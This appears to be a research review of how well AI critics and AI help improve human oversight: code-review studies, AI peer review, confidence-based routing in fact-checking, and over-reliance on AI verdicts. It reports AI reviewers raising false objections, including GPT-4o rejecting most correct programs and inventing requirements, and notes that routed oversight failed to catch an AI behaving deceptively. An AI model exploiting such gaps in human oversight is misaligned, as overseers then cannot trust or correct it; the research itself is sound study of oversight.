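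The developers reviewed some programs from scratch, some starting from a review by GPT-4, and some starting from a review that correctly covered every planted issue. The researchers had written the complete reviews themselves but told the developers that they were automatically generated.

| Starting point | Planted issues in the final review (median) | All issues reported (average) | Time taken (average) |
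|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50% | 7.7 | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 11.8 | 56 minutes |
| Complete review | Usually 100% | 9.6 | 57 minutes |

GPT-4's reviews led developers to report more issues, but not more of the planted ones. Two other developers rated GPT-4's additional points as less serious, on average, than the planted issues. One bug GPT-4 missed was a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16. The differences in time weren't statistically significant, and they don't suggest that either kind of review saved time.

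GPT-4's reviews covered 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers who started from these reviews kept 89% of the points in them. Developers working alone found half of the issues. If those with a GPT-4 review had found half of the issues that remained, they would have reached about 70% in total, but they reached only 50%. The 70% estimate is optimistic because some issues are probably hard for both people and GPT-4. But developers also tended to comment on the same lines as the AI review. Those who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371 different lines between them, compared with 484 for those who worked from scratch.

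A similar narrowing may have occurred in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With so few people, this could easily be chance.

Tufano and colleagues' study was also too small to rule out a real effect. Its results are compatible with GPT-4's reviews either halving or doubling the odds that a developer would report a planted issue. But the findings conflict less with those for CriticGPT than they might seem to. CriticGPT caught more bugs than the contractors did, so contractors who adopted its comments reported more bugs. GPT-4's reviews identified fewer of the planted issues than developers found alone, so adopting its comments couldn't help much unless the developers kept searching.

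The complete reviews show that developers will accept correct points, but not whether they would have rejected incorrect ones, because those reviews contained none. Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers inspect the code themselves before reading an automated review.

### Critics in everyday use

By December 2025, an AI reviewer checked every pull request at OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside the company, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). Unlike CriticGPT, this reviewer can read the whole project and run code, which helped it find more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms.

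OpenAI designed this reviewer to favour precision over recall, so it stays silent about some possible bugs to avoid raising too many false alarms. The reasoning is that developers will stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment with a formula that we can write as

value = *p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*.

Here, *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the time a correct comment saves, *V* is the time it takes to check the comment and *F* is the extra time a false alarm wastes. They don't give numbers, but suppose that a correct comment saves 60 minutes of later work, checking any comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15.

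| Share of comments that are correct | Calculation | Average value per comment |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 60 − 10 − 0.2 × 15 | 35 minutes saved |
| 33% | 0.33 × 60 − 10 − 0.67 × 15 | About zero |
| 20% | 0.2 × 60 − 10 − 0.8 × 15 | 10 minutes lost |

In this example, comments are worth making only if more than a third of them are correct. The threshold depends on how serious the bugs are. A comment that would save only 5 minutes, such as one about a typo in a private notebook, isn't worth 10 minutes of checking even if it's certain to be right. A comment that would prevent a security failure that takes 10 hours to repair is worth making even at 20% precision, with an average saving of 98 minutes.

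The formula covers only the comments the reviewer makes, not the bugs it misses, so a high average value doesn't show that the reviewer catches most bugs. For training new models, OpenAI makes the opposite choice and uses automated checks that catch as many mistakes as possible. False alarms matter less there because no developer has to read them.

When the deployed reviewer comments on a pull request, the author responds with a code change 52.7% of the time. This is only a rough measure of whether people accept the reviewer's comments. An author might ignore a correct comment about a small problem, or make a harmless change in response to a mistaken one, especially since OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, often helps make the change. The figure also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

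Authors changed the code after 46% of the AI reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% on pull requests written by people. The reviewer may be slightly worse at judging AI-written code, or people may be less inclined to revise it. In a separate test, the reviewer also found fewer known issues in Codex's code than in people's. But that test used only issues that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it left out anything the earlier reviewer had missed.

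Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes now need follow-up bug fixes, which would be better evidence that the reviewer prevents missed bugs, but they don't give figures. They also warn that teams could come to rely on the reviewer too much and treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

Developers were less receptive to another widely used tool, CodeRabbit. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 of its comments that developers had given feedback on, across 239 GitHub projects. Developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, and the rest led to discussion. They rejected comments mainly for being wrong, redundant, outside the scope of the change, or in conflict with what the developer intended. Comments about how the code worked were more likely to be invalid than comments about how easy it would be to maintain.

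The CodeRabbit study's 36.4% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 52.7%. The CodeRabbit study counted only comments that developers had responded to and judged acceptance from their feedback, whereas OpenAI counted changes to the code.

### What critics miss and what they wrongly reject

The way people ask for a critique can greatly affect how many false alarms they get. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five AI models a task description and a program, and asked them to judge, without running the code, whether the program met the description. On one set of problems, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain its objections and propose a fix.

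With the longer instructions, GPT-4o rejected all four buggy programs it had previously accepted, but it also rejected 77 more correct ones. In signal detection terms, its criterion shifted a long way towards flagging. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, changed much less on the same problems, from 26% to 36%.

Across all five models, almost half of the explanations for rejecting correct programs were claims of faulty logic, and 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. A reviewer might find such claims hard to dismiss because they sound like mistakes a programmer could make. The models were fairly old by late 2026, and a critic that can run the program can test many of its claims before making them.

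Newer critics with those tools can have the opposite problem. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All the changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests or a comparison with the official fix. The models could read the whole project and write and run their own tests.

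The AI reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong changes and rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones, depending on the model and its effort setting. The strongest model, Opus 5.5, did best at its high-effort setting, where it accepted 45% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% of the correct ones. If one in six incoming changes is wrong, filtering them with Opus 5.5 at this setting would raise the share of correct changes from 83% to 91%.

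In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the AI reviewer had described the defect in its comments. Another 146 reviews described the defect and rejected the change. Altogether, the AI reviewers described the defect in 52% of their reviews of wrong changes but rejected the change in only 41%. A developer who read the comments would therefore have learned of some defects that the pass-or-fail verdict did not show.

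However, some of these acceptances may have been reasonable. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test checked something the original request may not have required. Shen and colleagues found only six changes that clearly broke a requirement, and Opus 5.5 accepted one of those at high effort. AI models made these classifications and also decided which comments named the defect. No person validated either set of judgments.

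AI reviewers of scientific papers have particular trouble noticing missing information. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran 11 AI systems on them, including two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader has reason to ask whether the researchers left out inconvenient results.

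Combining several critics raises recall, but it also gives people more to read. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors but made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Many of the other comments may have been valid, since the original papers presumably had flaws too, but Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a similar trade-off from a trial at the AI conference AAAI, where people valued the thoroughness of AI reviews but complained about nitpicking, factual errors and misreadings of the papers.

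People aren't reliable at filtering out an AI reviewer's mistakes either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. They also gave their own ratings, and revised them about as rarely after seeing a wrong assessment (21%) as after seeing a correct one (17%). Many recognised that an assessment was wrong without changing their own rating, so final ratings alone would have underestimated how many errors they noticed.

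## Which form of AI help improves a reviewer's judgment, and which misleads?

AI help misleads reviewers most when it gives a wrong verdict with supporting reasoning. In the most detailed comparison so far, only quotations from web pages, shown without a verdict, significantly raised raters' accuracy on hard cases. That advantage disappeared once the raters had more practice. A verdict may still be more useful if the AI is right often enough.

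The main danger is what researchers call over-reliance, where reviewers follow AI help when it is wrong and do worse than they would without it. Average accuracy can hide over-reliance, because gains when the AI is right can outweigh losses when it is wrong. The most useful studies therefore report accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

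In confidence-based routing, an AI checker decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini models gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict served as the ground truth.

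Crowd raters and an AI fact-checker based on Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged the same sentences. The AI split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned from them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 on average. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. When confidence is below 62%, people decide instead. For example, 31 matching verdicts out of 33 give 94% confidence, so the AI's verdict stands, but 20 give only 61%, so the sentence goes to people.

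| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual crowd raters | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of crowd raters | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with low-confidence cases sent to people | 89.3% |
| AI, with low-confidence cases sent to people who saw evidence | 91.3% |

Routing improved on the AI even though people were less accurate than the AI overall. It sent 280 sentences to people, or 14.6% of the total. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided raters. If *s* is the share of cases sent to people, *H* is people's accuracy on those cases and *A* is the AI's,

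gain = *s* × (*H* − *A*) = 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points.

The AI alone misjudged about 236 sentences. Routing reduced that to about 205, or to about 167 if people saw evidence. These totals include both misses and false alarms, so they don't show how many inaccurate sentences were judged accurate.

The benefit of evidence is probably smaller than the table suggests. Some of the raters who saw it had practised in earlier rounds, whereas the 89.3% comes from the first round. In a later round with practised raters, routing reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to inflate the result.

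Routing helped much less on a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues collected 1,886 questions about science, long documents, factual claims and signs of deception for *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a follow-up led by Jain. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants answered them. On the questions used to test routing, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of people 49.9%. Routing raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

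People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect routing rule would have reached about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence was also little help in finding those questions, because it was similar for right and wrong answers. On the deception questions, it distinguished right from wrong answers no better than chance. Routing therefore works only if people are better than the AI at some cases and there is a way to find those cases.

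### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

Jain and colleagues also tested which kind of help works best on the hard cases. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output.

In an example from the paper, the AI checks a claim that strawberries provide a significant share of people's daily vitamin C needs. It quotes one source that gives the vitamin C content of strawberries as 58.8 mg per 100 g, and another that gives the adult requirement as 40 mg a day. Raters in the evidence group would see the AI's search results and quotations like these, and have to draw their own conclusion. Other groups would also see the AI's reasoning, its verdict of "Accurate", its confidence, or some combination of these.

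The table covers the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The figures are for individual raters, so they aren't comparable with the majority votes above.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change | 68.7% |
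| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposed arguments | No significant change | No significant change | 64.9% |

The overall figures are averages weighted by how often the AI was right. For the raters who saw quotations,

0.605 × 79.3 + 0.395 × 64.0 = 73.3.

The same calculation in reverse gives the 45% for raters who also saw reasoning and verdicts. They did better than anyone else when the AI was right, but worse than both chance and unaided raters when it was wrong, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

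Quotations may help even when the AI's conclusion is wrong, because the AI can find the right source and then misread it. If it had misread 58.8 mg as 5.88 mg and called the strawberry claim inaccurate, a rater who saw only the quotations could still have reached the right answer, but one who also saw the verdict and a fluent explanation would have had to notice the error and overrule the AI.

Showing the AI's confidence didn't prevent over-reliance. A verdict with a confidence score caused significant over-reliance even without any reasoning. The AI's confidence on these sentences was always between 50% and 62%, so the score gave raters little help in deciding which verdicts to distrust. The drop in accuracy from a verdict alone was not significant, but that is only weak evidence that showing one is safe. In the mammography experiment, suggested ratings without explanations seemed to mislead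 even very experienced radiologists. Fluent explanations could make the problem worse, though *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

Paying for accuracy didn't remove over-reliance either. Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, which suggests that saving effort isn't the only reason for over-reliance. With the bonus, the advantage of seeing evidence shrank from 6.0 points to 3.5 and was no longer significant.

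An earlier experiment found a similar contrast between evidence and verdicts. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 crowdworkers to check claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. One group saw passages from Wikipedia, and another saw ChatGPT's verdict and its explanation based on the same passages. The verdicts were right 78% of the time.

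| What crowdworkers saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two opposed explanations | 73% | 56% |

People judged claims about as accurately with passages (73%) as with ChatGPT's explanation (74%), and they took one minute per claim with the explanation, compared with two and a half with passages. A developer who compared only these averages would miss that people who saw the explanation were right only 35% of the time when ChatGPT was wrong, compared with 49% for people with no help. Adding the passages to the explanation didn't significantly reduce this harm, so showing people evidence doesn't reliably protect them when they also see a wrong verdict.

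Some people overruled ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, most often because the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about a man's death and burial false, then gave details that supported it. Each group had only 16 people, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

### Two opposed arguments

Showing reviewers the case for both sides should reduce over-reliance, because neither is presented as the AI's answer, and Si and colleagues found that it did. When ChatGPT's single verdict was wrong, people who saw explanations for both sides were right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw only the explanation for that verdict. But seeing both sides helped less than seeing the single explanation when the verdict was right, and overall it made people no more accurate than just reading the passages.

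One claim in that study was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. In separate explanations, ChatGPT cited Wikipedia both to support the claim and to argue that he ranked fifth, which was correct. Readers had no good way to choose between the two explanations without the right page, where they could look up his rank.

In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, showing raters AI arguments for both sides neither helped nor hurt them significantly. The researchers point out that they hadn't trained their AI to argue both sides, and that this form of help gave raters twice as much text to read as the next longest. Raters may have ignored it.

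*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a preliminary experiment in which 192 people discussed difficult two-choice questions with an older OpenAI model. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they also saw an argument for each of the two answers. The arguments may have helped slightly, but people who saw them still did no better than if they had accepted the model's every answer.

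All three experiments used a single exchange of arguments, and none used a model trained for debate. They don't rule out better results from longer debates in which each side can answer the other.

### When a verdict is the better choice

The results from Jain and colleagues suggest that verdicts help on average in some settings and hurt in others, depending on how often the AI is right. Compared with no help, reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong.

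The table below applies the accuracy rates from the 280 hard sentences to hypothetical sets of cases in which the AI is right more or less often. This assumes the rates stay the same, which they might not on easier cases.

| How often the AI is right | Person without help | Person with evidence | Person with reasoning and verdicts | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 72% | 65% | 50% |
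| 60.5% | 67% | 73% | 70% | 60.5% |
| 80% | 69% | 76% | 78% | 80% |
| 90% | 70% | 78% | 82% | 90% |

On these figures, verdicts become better than evidence once the AI is right about 74% of the time. But when the AI is right 80% or 90% of the time, it is more accurate alone than a person who has its verdict. Routing changes this comparison by removing the cases that are easy for the AI. Evidence may be better for the hard cases that remain, even if verdicts would produce higher accuracy across all cases.

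Doctors benefited more from verdicts with reasoning in a trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each of 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. About a quarter worked without AI help, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format of the advice | How often the AI was right | Gain over no help (95% confidence interval) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
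|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong.

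Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors, but the evidence is mixed. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation, so it doesn't seem to have made them better at rejecting bad advice. The advice that came with the reasoning was also better, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it more accurate.

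To separate these effects, the researchers looked only at patients for whom all three formats were right or all three were wrong, and found no significant advantage for the reasoning format. Another analysis, which used all the patients and adjusted for whether the advice was correct, still favoured reasoning. With four wrong diagnoses and 23 radiologists in the reasoning group, the trial has only about 92 decisions that show how people respond to reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

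The list of five diagnoses was more misleading, although doctors often use such lists to avoid settling on one explanation too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can make doctors feel that it covers every possibility, which discourages them from thinking of a sixth. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues saw something similar when they showed people an AI's two most likely answers. People tended to favour the first answer even when the second was right. Their accuracy improved by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right, but by only 5.3 points (not significant) on those it had got wrong.

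The radiology trial doesn't directly contradict the results from Jain and colleagues. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time when it gave its reasoning, and in the table of hypothetical cases, a verdict could beat evidence at an accuracy well below that. Radiologists also know more about scans than crowd raters know about the topics of random sentences, which probably makes it easier for them to resist a wrong verdict. The trial had no group that saw only relevant evidence, such as textbook passages, so it can't show whether that would have worked better.

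### Warning reviewers about doubtful verdicts

A verdict would do less harm if reviewers knew when to distrust it. After their trial of erroneous advice, Qazi and colleagues tested this idea in another trial, published in June 2026. Physicians who saw signals from three other AI models about the advice's likely accuracy scored higher than those who didn't.

Signals from other models may differ when the first model is confidently wrong, so they can flag errors that its own confidence can't. Unlike evidence, which helps a physician judge the case, these signals mainly help the physician decide how far to trust the advice. A physician who follows them without examining the case is still relying on AI, though on several models instead of one.

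### Does the combination beat the AI alone?

Most studies of AI help compare people who have it with people who don't. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that had also measured the AI working alone. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' average scores. People with AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23).

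The result depended heavily on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
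| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. For example, people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for overruling the AI.

Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. These papers cover many kinds of work besides checking, such as writing and programming. Still, the CriticGPT teams fit the pattern, since they covered no more of the serious problems than CriticGPT did alone.

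Explanations made no significant difference in the older analysis, but in the newer one, people gained more from AI when it explained its output. That gain doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors, because if an AI is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to accept everything will also raise their accuracy. The comparison is also exploratory, and studies that provide explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

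Recchia and colleagues found signs that an influential earlier success may have had a similar cause. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to an AI model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual questions and found that people did best when they hadn't talked to the model, and that longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so talking may not have caused the errors. But the pattern fits a strategy of answering the questions you know and accepting the AI's answers to the rest. People using that strategy can score higher than they or the AI would alone without detecting any of the AI's errors, and the benefit shrinks as the AI gets better at the questions people can already answer.

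The combination that Jain and colleagues tested beat both people and AI, but only because of the routing. When raters judged every sentence with AI help, they were still less accurate than the AI alone.

### When the same help stops working

Help that improves raters' accuracy can stop doing so as they gain experience. Jain and colleagues repeated part of their experiment after the raters had gained experience, including on fact-checking tasks for other teams. Without help, individual raters now judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. On the hard sentences, unaided raters were right 74.1% of the time, and seeing evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, did significantly worse, at 70.0%.

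Practised raters may have become good enough at searching to find the same evidence themselves. The AI was also still right on only 60.5% of the hard sentences, so a rater who could judge 74% correctly had more correct judgments that a wrong AI verdict could change.

The order in which reviewers see information may also matter. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on surgery, two areas of law and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

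The suggestions didn't help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer without research. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Researching GPT-4's answers made participants more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Their written comments suggest this was because many looked for something that contradicted the AI, didn't find it, and concluded that the AI must be right. They didn't know the field, so they could easily have overlooked a contradiction or failed to recognise one. The research was still of some use, because participants became more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

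These participants had access to the whole web, but they saw a verdict first. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the raters who benefited from evidence saw quotations and no verdict. The two experiments differed in many other ways, including question difficulty, so they can't show that seeing the verdict first made the difference. A direct test would give one group of reviewers the evidence before the verdict and another group the same evidence after it.

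Breaking a task into parts can also misdirect reviewers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks and send the low-confidence ones to people. This seemed to help with questions about long documents, where people could check separate facts. It failed on every question about whether an AI was behaving deceptively. For example, when the AI had been giving gardening advice, the subtasks were about gardening, and none covered whether the AI was acting suspiciously.

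In 2026, researchers who had worked on combining human and AI judgments at Google DeepMind left to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit. Coefficient Giving is backing it with $11 million, including $4 million pledged for later. For its first six months, Sampura plans to focus on building better "judges", which can be people, AI models or combinations of the two, and comparing them on a public leaderboard covering many kinds of task. It then wants to use the best judges to train, test and monitor leading models.

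A leaderboard of this kind needs reliable ground truth on questions that current AI models get wrong. Jain and colleagues expect this ground truth to become harder to collect as models improve, because experts will have more trouble telling whether their own verdicts are better than the AI's.
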